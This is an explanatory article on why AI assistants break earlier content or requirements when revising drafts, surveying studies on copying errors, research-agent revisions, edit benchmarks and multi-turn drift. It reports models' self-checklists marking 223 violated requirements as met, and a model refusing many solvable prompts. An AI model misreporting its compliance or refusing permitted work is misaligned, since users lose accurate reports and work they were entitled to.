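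In the podcast review that Yen and colleagues recorded, DeepSeek V4 Pro met every requirement, so requirements 4 and 11 were compatible, even though GPT-5.2 seemed to be trading one against the other. One valid output from any source is enough to show that requirements are compatible.

A success doesn't show that a small correction would have worked, because the fresh output may be a completely different poster. It will have a cello only if the tester adds the cello to the list.

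A model's failure to meet every requirement doesn't necessarily mean that the requirements conflict. Vasileva's main experiment used only combinations that had passed her compatibility checker, and the models still failed most of the long ones. With eight requirements, they met each one about 41% of the time on average but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the strongest, fell below 50% at seven requirements. Some failures had little to do with difficulty. GPT-5.2 refused to answer about half of the solvable prompts that it failed, and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth to second place once it had more room to write. Real requests are usually easier, but Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM* that GPT-4 still missed at least one requirement in over 21% of cases. In one case, the request was for a holiday tweet with no hashtags, which is plainly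 possible.

Repeated attempts help, but less than one might expect. If each attempt had a 5.7% chance of success, ten independent attempts would all fail 56% of the time. In practice, attempts aren't independent. When Vasileva gave three models five tries each, the models tended to fail the same prompts again, so the gain was only about two-fifths of what independent tries would have produced.

The test also helps measure how much a system loses by receiving requirements one at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that scores fell by an average of 39% when models received a task over several turns instead of all at once. Part of such a gap could come from rewording the task to split it up, so *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) includes a version that lists all the pieces in one message. If models do well with the list but badly turn by turn, the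 wording isn't the cause. *Found in Conversation* (2026) uses the score on such a list as the ceiling for what a model could achieve over several turns, since both versions carry the same information.

That ceiling is less reliable for images. *EdiVal-Agent* (2025) compared giving an image editor up to three changes in one prompt with giving them one at a time. Editors that handled their own earlier outputs well tended to succeed more often when they made the changes separately. A failed all-at-once request may therefore mean only that the editor is bad at compound instructions. However, *MIRAGE* (2026) found that errors accumulated in step-by-step editing and that the base model still changed things it shouldn't have.

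When every attempt to meet a set of requirements fails, the surest evidence that they conflict is a proof, such as showing that eight items of at least 15 words each cannot fit within a 100-word limit. Without a proof, the tester can remove one requirement and try again. If an attempt then succeeds, the removed requirement may have conflicted with the rest, or the shorter list may just be easier to satisfy. Removing a different requirement of similar difficulty helps to distinguish these explanations. If the outputs pass only when the word limit is removed, and not when an equally demanding requirement is removed, the word limit is probably the source of the conflict.

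## Rewriting a whole document to change one part

When requirements are compatible and a new version still breaks one of them, the cause is often how the system made the change. Many assistants rewrite a whole report when asked to correct one date. With full regeneration, the system must correctly reproduce every fact, number and citation that nobody wanted to change.

### What has to come out right again

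A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it rewrites a document, it can read the previous version, but it must write every token again, even in sentences that should stay the same. Each token carries a small risk of error.

Suppose a report is 3,000 tokens long, or roughly 2,200 words, and the model miscopies one token in 10,000. The chance of at least one unintended change depends on how much text the model writes per correction:

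| Text written per correction | After one correction | After five corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Whole report (3,000 tokens) | 26% | 78% |
| One section (300 tokens) | 3% | 14% |
| One sentence (30 tokens) | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The error rate is invented, and many slips would be harmless. But a wrong digit in a price matters, and it tends to stay because the model works from the latest version and will copy the wrong price as accurately as the right one.

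Better training doesn't automatically solve this. According to *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), training minimises the average error per token, which doesn't guarantee that a long output is entirely correct. In the example above, a model that gets 99.99% of tokens right still damages a quarter of the reports. The paper also suggests that training models to be helpful and concise may bias them toward summarising or restructuring long passages. If so, some losses happen because the model is rewording the text, not because it is miscopying it. A reworded paragraph may keep every fact, or it may omit one the user needed.

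### How well models copy

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested copying with nothing to correct. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro had to repeat strings of two symbols and turn a series of measurements into a Python list. All three models failed on a substantial share of inputs, although the inputs were well within the length they can read. On longer inputs, the share of perfect copies often fell well below half.

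A model has two natural ways to copy. It can keep count of its place in the source, or it can look at the last few tokens it wrote, find the same sequence in the source, and write whatever comes next there. Counting is hard for these models because the distance between a token and its copy changes with the length of the text. Matching is easier, but it fails when the same sequence occurs in several places. For example, if a museum's price list has "Open Tuesday to Sunday, adults" under four galleries, with a different price after each, a model that copies by matching could write the wrong gallery's price.

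Wen and colleagues argue that models use a mixture of the two methods. They repeated a short block of symbols up to a length of 1,000 and then changed some symbols at random. The fewer symbols they changed, the less often each model copied the string perfectly. They also built models that give every token a row and a column number, so that a token and its copy share a column. After some training on copying, a version with 1.4 billion parameters did better than the three far larger models.

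Those strings were repetitive by design, so the failure rates don't carry over to ordinary prose. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used more natural material, including contract clauses, passages from scientific articles and Python code. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave exactly the right text for only 56% of the contract items, but this task also required it to find the right clause and put it into a structured format, so miscopying doesn't explain all the failures. The typical errors were writing a plausible but wrong token in the middle of a passage and continuing past the end of the passage. One model copying a random key wrote a lowercase "p" instead of a capital "P" but got everything around it right.

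The models usually scored the correct token well above the alternatives, and errors clustered where the gap was small, so the risk is less evenly spread than in the 3,000-token example. Training can also reduce it. Three small open models produced exact copies 52% of the time on average across the tests, and 91% after training on the same kinds of task.

### Five research agents revise their reports

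To revise a report, a system has to decide what to change as well as copy the rest. Chen and colleagues studied this in an evaluation called MR DRE. They tested five agents from 2025 that search the web and write long reports with citations. The agents answered 266 research questions, each with a checklist of what a good report should cover, and then revised their reports based on feedback.

A language model played the user. To give content feedback, it took a checklist item that the report had missed and casually asked for that material. To give format feedback, it asked only for changes in presentation, such as a glossary or bold type for key terms. In a third condition, the agent that wrote the report received one fixed sentence asking it to reflect on the report and revise it. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 100 content and format requests and judged all of them natural.

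| Agent | Fix rate, content | Fix rate, format | Break rate, content | Break rate, format | Break rate, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 98.5% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 85.5% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 91.1% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 90.2% | 94.3% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
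| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 94.9% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |
| Average | 91.9% | 92.9% | 31.5% | 20.7% | 13.0% |

Chen and colleagues' main results give average break rates of 31% for content feedback and 21% for format feedback. Their abstract gives 16–28%, which matches the range across agents when each agent's rates for content feedback, format feedback and reflection are averaged. The low rate for reflection brings those averages down, so the 31% is the better guide for a user who asks for a missing fact.

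Format feedback gives the clearest evidence against rewriting, because a request such as adding a glossary doesn't require changing the existing content. Yet every agent covered less of the checklist after format feedback on all three sets of questions, by between 1 and 16 points. In one example, the user asked for more varied sentence lengths in a report on the software company Palantir. The agent's new version of the company's history left out the final paragraph and added claims that weren't in the original, such as that Palantir's software linked financial records and travel logs. Break rates don't count additions like these, so they understate how much a rewrite changes.

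Regeneration may not be the whole explanation. Research agents can also search the web again during a revision and replace good material with what they find. Chen and colleagues write that they don't yet fully understand the causes.

### Why citations suffer most

A rewrite can keep a claim but lose its citation. The text reads just as well afterwards, so a user is unlikely to notice.

The first reports from OpenAI's agent made an average of 64 factual claims, and the cited sources supported about 21 of them. After one content correction, the reports made about 55 claims, and the sources supported only about 11. The reports lost 13% of their claims and 45% of their supported claims. Sonar did worse when told only to reflect, and 68% of its revised reports had no citations.

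DR Tulu, by contrast, averaged 43 supported claims before a content correction and 42 after. Its break rate for content was still 23.5%, so an agent can preserve its citations and still lose other material. Chen and colleagues left Tongyi DeepResearch out of the citation results because its developers hadn't trained it to cite.

### Corrections that undo earlier corrections

Chen and colleagues took 75 of the questions through four versions, with one content correction between consecutive versions. They compared each agent with an ideal one that makes every correction and breaks nothing. By the fourth version, OpenAI's agent was 9 points behind the ideal and Sonar was 26 behind.

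With Sonar, the share of past corrections still in place fell from 90% to 66%. By the fourth version, one of the user's three requested changes was missing on average. Sonar still had the earlier requests in its input. It also made about 90% of new corrections, so a user who checked only the latest request would have seen little wrong.

The break rate fell when the user named several targets at once. The researchers suggest that agents make less disruptive edits when they have more to fix. This seems at odds with their explanation that reflection broke less than content feedback because specific requests lead to more aggressive edits. Perhaps a single request shifts the whole rewrite toward its topic. In one of their examples, the user asked for more about DeepSeek's R1 model, and the opening section changed from being about the V3 model to being about R1. A small part of the effect may also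 come from how the break rate is calculated. It includes items that the report only partly covers, and these are unlikely to get worse when the user is asking for them.

Either way, users can preserve more of a document by saving up corrections and requesting them in one rewrite. If each rewrite breaks a quarter of what was right and none of it is later restored, three rewrites leave 42% intact, while one leaves 75%.

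### An edit plan and a separate reviser

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's feedback into a step-by-step plan of local edits, with an instruction to make only those edits. In the second, a general-purpose model, Qwen3-30B, took over the revision and could search the web up to ten times.

| Agent | Remedy | Break rate, content | Break rate, format | Change in share of cited claims that sources support, content feedback |
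|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | 29.6% | 19.1% | −22 points |
| OpenAI | Edit plan | 16.1% | 14.5% | −26 points |
| OpenAI | Separate reviser | 10.7% | 16.8% | −30 points |
| DR Tulu | None | 25.6% | 13.1% | −4 points |
| DR Tulu | Edit plan | 14.1% | 12.1% | +1 point |
| DR Tulu | Separate reviser | 9.5% | 12.6% | −8 points |

Both remedies worked well for content feedback. The reviser cut the break rate by almost two-thirds, and coverage then rose by 5 to 6 points after a correction. The reviser was a fairly small model with no special training in research, which suggests that the original agents' habits were a large part of the problem. Neither remedy did much for format feedback, and the reviser made citations worse, possibly because it hadn't read the report's sources.

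The remaining 10% of breaks is hard to interpret. Even with an edit plan, the agent and the reviser both had to output the complete report, so they could still miscopy it. But the judge's inconsistency can also produce false breaks. In the earlier worked example, a judge that got 5% of its verdicts wrong reported a break rate of 6.6% on an unchanged document. The researchers' manual check of 30 reported breaks supports the higher figures better than the lower ones, because false breaks make up a larger share of reported breaks when real ones are rare. Grading the same report twice would have shown how much of the 10% was real.

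OpenAI's larger o3 research agent still had a break rate of 19.1% under content feedback when the researchers ran it on ten questions. A stronger model might break less, but ten questions are too few for a firm comparison.

A patch avoids copying the unchanged text. In *PatchWrite* (2026), a one-line patch and a rewritten section both repaired the defect, and readers preferred the patched draft in all 16 pairs where the facts were not supposed to change.

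### Models that keep more of the old text

If rewriting causes the losses, a model that reuses more of its previous text should introduce fewer regressions. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*. They ran three models on 50 tasks each inside LangChain's research agent, which writes the report from scratch on every turn. The feedback described weaknesses in the research, such as relying on annual figures where quarterly ones were needed, and left the agent to find the missing facts.

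The first round of feedback helped all three models. The second helped only one of them much. The researchers compared the second and third versions of each report to see how much text had survived:

| Model | Cited sources kept | Five-word sequences kept | Break rate | Checklist items gained | Checklist items lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 2% | 24% | 219 | 281 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37% | 7% | 19% | 237 | 211 |
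| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 54% | 27% | 9% | 197 | 123 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained the fewest items but had the largest net gain because it lost so few. GPT-4.1 gained more and still ended up worse than before. These gains include any previously failed item that the new version met, whether or not the feedback pointed to it, so they aren't comparable with the 90% fix rates in MR DRE.

Three models are too few to prove that keeping text prevents breaks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also wrote the best first drafts and used far more computing than the others. GPT-4.1 kept only 2% of its five-word sequences but 76% of the checklist items it had met, so new wording doesn't always mean lost content.

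In one case, GPT-4.1 was analysing the finances of CME Group, an operator of financial exchanges. When it rewrote its analysis after feedback, it found a correct cash-flow figure that it had missed before. But it also replaced a correct net income figure with a wrong one and dropped a $500 million note due in 2028 from the list of debts. It declared another quarter's cash flow unavailable, and every calculation that depended on that figure failed.

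### Twenty edits with nobody checking

The research agents had a simulated user who kept asking for what was missing. DELEGATE-52, the benchmark behind the delegation study described earlier, had no such user, and Laban and colleagues let the damage build up. They used real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens from fields such as accounting and music notation. In the main experiment, 19 models had no editing tools, so they had to write out the whole file for every edit.

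Each run chained ten pairs of an edit and its inverse, for 20 edits in all. For a selection of models, the reconstruction scores show how much of the original content was still there:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs that lost 10 or more points in a single pair of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
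| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 62.2% | 49.5% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

The average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. A good score after two edits didn't guarantee a good one later. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% at first, but GPT-5 finished at 48% and Kimi K2.5 at 64%.

The damage didn't build up evenly. After ten pairs of edits, GPT-5.4 had kept 71.5% of the content, whereas 56% would have remained if it had kept 94.3% in every pair. Most documents had fewer than ten edit pairs, so the later pairs repeated earlier ones, and content that had survived an edit once was probably more likely to survive it again. But GPT-5.4 was still losing content after 100 edits, when 59% remained.

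Within a single run, the models often made several edits with almost no loss and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one pair of edits. These large failures accounted for over 80% of the total loss. Independent errors in single tokens can't be the main cause, because they would have produced small, steady losses. So a user who has seen five edits go well has only weak evidence that the sixth will too.

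The stronger models' errors were also harder to notice. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the frontier models mostly kept it but got it wrong. For example, a wrong quantity in a recipe is harder to spot than a missing ingredient.

Longer documents degraded more, as expected from the copying argument. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 60% on documents of 10,000. The models also normally received several related documents that were irrelevant to the task, and without them GPT-5.4's final score rose from 71.5% to 77.8%.

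Python was the main exception. Seventeen of the 19 models scored at least 98% on it after 20 edits, the level Laban and colleagues set for calling a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better on code and on highly structured, repetitive documents than on prose. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that repetition makes copying harder, because Wen and colleagues counted any wrong symbol as a failure, while DELEGATE-52 measures whether the content survived a demanding transformation. Models have probably also been trained on far more Python than textile patterns.

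### Why basic tools did not help

An agent with tools can search and replace, or run a short program, without changing the rest of the file. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing them and running code. After 20 edits, all four scored lower with tools than without them, by an average of 6 points. GPT-5.2 had the smallest drop, from 66.1% without tools to 63.4% with them. GPT-5.4 dropped from 71.5% to 68.3% but still had the highest score.

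The models often used tools to write out whole files, which still regenerates the content and so doesn't protect it. GPT-4.1 changed documents by writing out files 75% of the time and by running code only 10% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the shares were 49% and 45%. Using tools also meant reading two to five times as much text, which can itself lower performance.

The edits were also poorly suited to tools. The researchers avoided tasks that a short program could do, so most edits, such as sorting expenses into categories, needed a close reading of the whole document. Correcting one date is much easier to do locally, so the result is weak evidence about whether tools help with small corrections.

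Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up to the study, likewise describes the set-up as simplified and unrepresentative of production systems, which can add checks and software built for a particular kind of document. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19–34%, a range that fits the five best scores, and the loss for Python at under 1%. It describes the benchmark as a stress test and not a measure of task success or user satisfaction.

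DELEGATE-52 can't measure how often an ordinary correction goes wrong. No user points out errors between edits, so an error that a user would have spotted at once stays in the document. The edits are also much larger than most corrections. But the benchmark does reveal damage that a user who checks only the requested change would miss, including damage to parts of the document that no checklist covers.

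### Newer systems and office files

The models in these experiments are older than the ones people use at the end of 2026, and progress has been fast. In DELEGATE-52, the GPT family's score rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months. More recent tests mostly use office files, which agents can edit with code.

In *WordEval* (2026), Claude Opus 5 edited Word documents and failed 83 cases. In 59 of them, it delivered a valid document that contained an error. In only 5 of those 59, the main error was changing something it should have left alone. In 23, it added or changed the right thing but used the wrong setting, such as the wrong numbering format for footnotes. The research agents, by contrast, made the requested change but damaged the rest. However, each case was counted under only one type of error, so a document with both a wrong setting and a stray change might have been counted only for the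 wrong setting.

Agents still struggle with harder tasks. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) checked whether three office agents made the requested edits and preserved the content they were supposed to keep. OpenAI's Codex passed 42 of 50 easy tasks and 34 of 50 medium ones. None of the three agents passed any of the 50 hard tasks, though they delivered valid files. A pass required meeting every check, so these failures don't show how much the agents damaged content they should have preserved. *DocOps* (2026) likewise found that performance dropped substantially when agents had to keep track of a document over many steps and preserve its structure.

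## Losing hold of requirements stated earlier

Rewriting a document can damage anything in it. Some requirements, though, appear only in the conversation, such as a word limit or a ban on exclamation marks that the user set several messages earlier. A system can break one of these in a new sentence even if it copies every old sentence perfectly.

### Three different failures

Suppose the librarian asked for one column, and three turns later the poster has two again. The assistant may no longer recall the request. It may recall the request and use two columns anyway. Or it may have contradicted itself by noting both one column and two columns as current instructions. Three checks tell these failures apart:

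| Failure | Check | Result for the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't recall the requirement | Ask the assistant to list the requirements | The list leaves out the single column |
| Recalls it and violates it | Compare the poster with the list | The list has one column, the poster has two |
| Contradicts itself | See whether any poster could meet the whole list | The list demands one column and two columns |

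The librarian sees the same two-column poster each time, but the remedies differ. A reminder can supply a missing requirement, but it gives no new information to an assistant that already has a correct list.

### Puzzles checked by a solver

Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, tested four open models from 2025 on DRIFT-Bench, a set of 816 logic-grid, scheduling and seating problems. Each conversation has four to ten turns, and each turn adds one to three requirements, such as keeping Bob off Tuesday's schedule. Kawada's generator added requirements only if some answer could still meet all the requirements so far.

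At every turn, the model proposes an answer, such as a seating plan. A separate step extracts the new requirements and adds them to a requirement ledger, a list of active requirements kept outside the output. A solver, a program that can work out whether any answer meets a set of formal conditions, then checks the answer and the ledger. If no answer could meet every requirement in the ledger, the ledger contradicts itself. If the ledger is consistent but the answer breaks one of its requirements, Kawada calls the failure "satisfiable drift", although it can happen in a single turn.

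Under the best method, which gave models feedback and up to two more attempts, 98% to 100% of each of the four models' remaining wrong answers violated a consistent ledger. Even with this help, the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 93% at turn one to 40% at turn ten. Of its 2,117 wrong answers over all turns, 2,115 violated a consistent ledger.

Kawada describes this as models forgetting their commitments, but the experiment didn't test recall, because the ledger was in the prompt and the model could read the earlier requirements that it broke.

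Most of the decline could occur even if the model handled each requirement as well at turn ten as at turn one, because the chance of meeting every requirement falls as requirements accumulate. If the model met each turn's new requirements with a probability of 93%, independently of the other turns, it would meet all ten turns' requirements 48% of the time (0.93^10). The observed rate of 40% is only a little lower.

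Some puzzles are also much harder than others. By the last turn, a scheduling problem had about 13 requirements on average and a seating problem about 11, yet gpt-oss-120b got 87% of scheduling answers right and only 36% of seating answers. The structure of seating problems would explain that difference, since moving one guest changes who sits next to several others, but forgetting wouldn't. No method was tested with all the requirements given at once, so the results don't show how much of the decline the conversation itself caused.

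### The repair method

Kawada's method, MUS-Repair, takes its name from the minimal unsatisfiable subset, a group of requirements that no answer can meet together but that becomes possible if any one of them goes. Suppose a ledger for a training day contains these entries:

1. Budgeting comes before hiring.
2. Hiring comes before safety.
3. Safety comes before budgeting.
4. Lunch is at noon.

No schedule can meet entries 1 to 3 together, though any two of them are compatible. The solver therefore returns those three and leaves out lunch (entry 4), and the model tries again with only the relevant clash pointed out. The set is minimal because dropping any one entry resolves the clash, but it need not be the smallest clash in the ledger. If a fifth entry put lunch at one o'clock, entries 4 and 5 would form a smaller clash, and entries 1 to 3 would still be minimal.

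This part of the method was rarely needed. The original requirements were always compatible, so a contradictory ledger meant that the extraction step had misread something. That happened 212 times with Qwen3-32B and no more than four times with any other model. Usually the ledger was fine but the answer conflicted with it. The model was then told only that there was a conflict, not which requirement it had broken.

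The whole procedure still helped every model. Accuracy rose from 28% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 69% for gpt-oss-20b. But gpt-oss-20b had a contradictory ledger only twice, so its gain must have come from the extra attempts and the other feedback. Some of that feedback concerned incomplete or badly formatted answers, which are easier to fix. With Qwen3-8B, a retry produced a correct answer in 66% of cases where the first answer was incomplete, but in only 4% where it conflicted with the ledger. Kawada didn't vary the number of retries, so it's unclear how much a plain second attempt would have achieved.

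Kawada suggests testing the answer against each ledger entry and sending the failed entries back to the assistant. In the poster example, the assistant would learn that the column layout was wrong, rather than only that there was a mistake somewhere.

### Models that can repeat the brief and still break it

The similarly named DriftBench does test recall. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs from 24 fields, each with five to eight hard requirements, such as a resource limit or a minimum sample size. In one condition, a simulated researcher then asked for improvements over several turns, such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". The analysis covers 2,116 of the 2,146 published runs, excluding 30 from an abandoned pilot.

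After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked a copy of the conversation to restate the brief, so the question couldn't influence the next proposal. The final restatements were 97.3% accurate on average. The brief was still in the conversation, so this was not a demanding memory test, but it shows that the models could find the requirements when asked. Kruthof then counted runs in which the model restated the brief correctly but the final proposal stretched or violated at least one hard requirement:

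| Model | Such runs, judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Such runs, judged by GPT-5.4 | Requirements not fully met, judged by Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

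The rates in the first two columns are high partly because a run counts if it stretches even one requirement. Opus classed 91% of these runs as stretches rather than clear violations. The two judges also differ in strictness, although both found that adherence fell by about a third of a point on a 0–4 scale under pressure. Human ratings are a more stable reference, and they show an outright violation in 7.7% of the proposals written in one go and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

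These figures include requirements that the first draft already failed, so they aren't break rates. Gemini Flash-Lite's turn-by-turn scores show the regressions better. About 42% of its first drafts failed at least one requirement, rising to 79% after one request for improvement and 87% by turn five. The failure rate didn't jump this way when the user only wrote "Continue", so the content of the requests caused most of the increase. GPT-5.4 received the same requests and never went above 21%.

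Some requests were in tension with the brief, because adding a component usually costs money. Models broke resource limits 19.8% of the time but prohibitions only 2.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 usually met both the request and the limit, and no model had permission to drop the limit. However, a real researcher who asks for another component might also accept a larger budget, in which case the old limit would no longer apply.

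Kruthof instructed the models to end with a checklist of requirements. Five commercial models stretched or violated 282 requirements. Their checklists included 229 of these, marking 223 as met and none as broken. Asking an assistant whether it followed the brief is therefore a poor substitute for checking the output.

Reminders helped only some models. When Kruthof had the models go back over the brief after turns two and four, the share of non-compliant runs fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B and from 99% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (judged by GPT-5.4). The share hardly changed for Llama or the two Gemini models. The modest effect fits the restatement results, since most of the models already had the brief available but were not using it.

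### Standing instructions and earlier versions

Research briefs are more formal than most chats. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, used 273 conversations that AI agents drafted and people edited, each with at most ten turns. The model has to write the last reply. Three of the four categories bear on regressions:

- Instruction retention: the user sets a rule at the start, such as never suggesting films rated 15 or 18, and later asks for historical films.
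- Versioned editing: the user revises something several times and then refers to an earlier version, such as the schedule before a workshop's end time changed.
- Self-coherence: the model has told the user to register an e-reader after connecting to wifi, and the user later says that only choosing a book remains.

A model that agrees with the user about the e-reader contradicts its own earlier advice. The researchers wrote one yes/no question to grade each reply, such as whether any suggested dessert contains nuts when the user's girlfriend is allergic to them. An LLM judge using these questions agreed with human raters about 94% of the time, compared with 37% for a judge that read the whole conversation and received only general criteria.

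The best of the first six models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 41.4% on average. It passed 59% of the instruction-retention tests but only 24% of the versioned-editing ones, while OpenAI's o1-preview passed 34% and 39%, respectively. These scores understate ordinary performance because the researchers kept only conversations that at least three of the six models failed. The scores also showed no visible trend with the number of turns, which suggests that length alone wasn't the difficulty.

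Later models do much better. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) replaced the judge model and revised about 54 ambiguous tasks, so newer scores aren't strictly comparable with the original ones. Gemini 3 Pro led the results Scale Labs published for models of late 2025 with 65.7%, ahead of GPT-5.1 Thinking at 63.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking at 59.0%. A later Scale Labs leaderboard has GPT-6.1 Sol at 82.0%, Gemini 4 Argon at 78.7% and Muse Spark at 75.5%, with margins of error of four to five points. The best model still fails almost one test in five. These scores are averages, so it's unclear from them whether versioned editing remains the weak spot.

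### When a request arrives in pieces

People often leave out details and supply them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* isolates the effect of this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one example, a user asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the message about melting will give three hours and then have to revise it to five.

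*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tested 15 models on six tasks, including code, database queries and summaries. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, their score was 95.1% of their score on the original instruction. Rewording therefore explains little of the 39% fall mentioned earlier. The scoring even favoured the gradual version, because each conversation received the score of its best attempt.

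Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Each instruction was run ten times per model and setting. In the gradual version, good runs (the 90th percentile) scored about 16% lower than before, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. One different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation, and lowering the temperature did little to help.

Spreading a task over several turns was not enough to cause the problem. In a small test with two GPT models, translation quality didn't fall when the source text arrived two sentences at a time, probably because each sentence could be translated separately. The other tasks required models to revise an existing answer. The researchers identified four behaviors that made these revisions go badly. Models answered too early and filled gaps with guesses, relied too heavily on their earlier wrong answers,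 paid more attention to the first and last messages than to those in between, and wrote long replies that introduced further assumptions.

The most revealing test added reminders for two models on four of the tasks:

| Setting | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
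| One piece per turn, repeating earlier pieces each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, then a final message with all pieces | 76.6 | 66.5 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in the last row than with the single list, even though the final message in that row contains the same information. The difference was the earlier conversation, which included the model's own failed attempts. Restating every requirement in the newest message was not enough to cancel the influence of those earlier turns.

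These models date from 2025 or earlier. *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the machine-learning conference's award committee discussed the models' age and still considered the conclusions relevant. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss was 33% in a rerun on newer models, down from 39%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

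Many of these failures aren't strictly regressions, because a model can't deliberately meet a requirement the user hasn't mentioned yet. But they show how badly an early guess can affect later versions, and a user who corrects a first draft faces much the same problem.

### How a wrong draft pulls the next one toward it

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, measured this influence directly. They gave 11 reasoning models problems in maths, science, coding and puzzles, either with no draft or with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt. They told the models to check each draft before solving the problem. To keep the drafts plausible, they used problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. These are the results for 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition:

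| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |

The strongest models lost little, and the weaker ones lost a lot. A typical drop across the study was 10–20 points.

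To see whether models were following the drafts or were merely distracted, the researchers used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. A program represented each answer as a tree, with numbers at the tips and operations at the branches, and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Answers that models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were noticeably closer in structure to that draft than answers they wrote without seeing it.

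When the models were told that the draft was wrong, their accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks, and their answers still resembled the draft. When the models had checked the draft and correctly rejected it, the Nemotron models largely recovered, but gpt-oss-20b continued to do badly. When gpt-oss-20b repeatedly revised its own previous answer, its accuracy fell over the rounds, while a majority vote among independent answers kept improving.

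This could explain why the wrong date, 12 July, comes back in version 4 of the librarian's poster. It is still in the conversation, both in version 1 and in the message that complained about it. This is only a possibility, because Cheng and colleagues studied problems with wrong solutions, and a poster with one wrong date is mostly right. Correct drafts generally improved the models' answers, so the same tendency may also help the model keep correct details such as the cello.

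### Whether to start again

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* recommends asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then taking the result to a new conversation. This removes the failed attempts while keeping the requirements. Kruthof's restatement results suggest that recent models can list requirements reliably, but the briefs in that work arrived in a single message, and a list drawn from a scattered conversation would need more checking. It would also leave out anything the user liked but never mentioned.

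A new conversation is also a full regeneration, so every requirement is at risk again. In the earlier example of a draft that meets 11 of 12 requirements, one correction completes it 51% of the time at a 5% break rate, 28% at 10%, and 8% at 20%. If a fresh draft meets each requirement independently with probability 0.9, it is complete 0.9^12, or 28%, of the time. With these numbers, correcting is better than starting over as long as the break rate is below the 10% rate at which a fresh draft misses requirements.

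That calculation leaves out drag, which favours restarting when the draft's basic approach is wrong. Correcting a poster with the wrong date is usually better than restarting, since little is wrong with its design. The case for a new conversation is stronger when a program is built on a misreading of the task.

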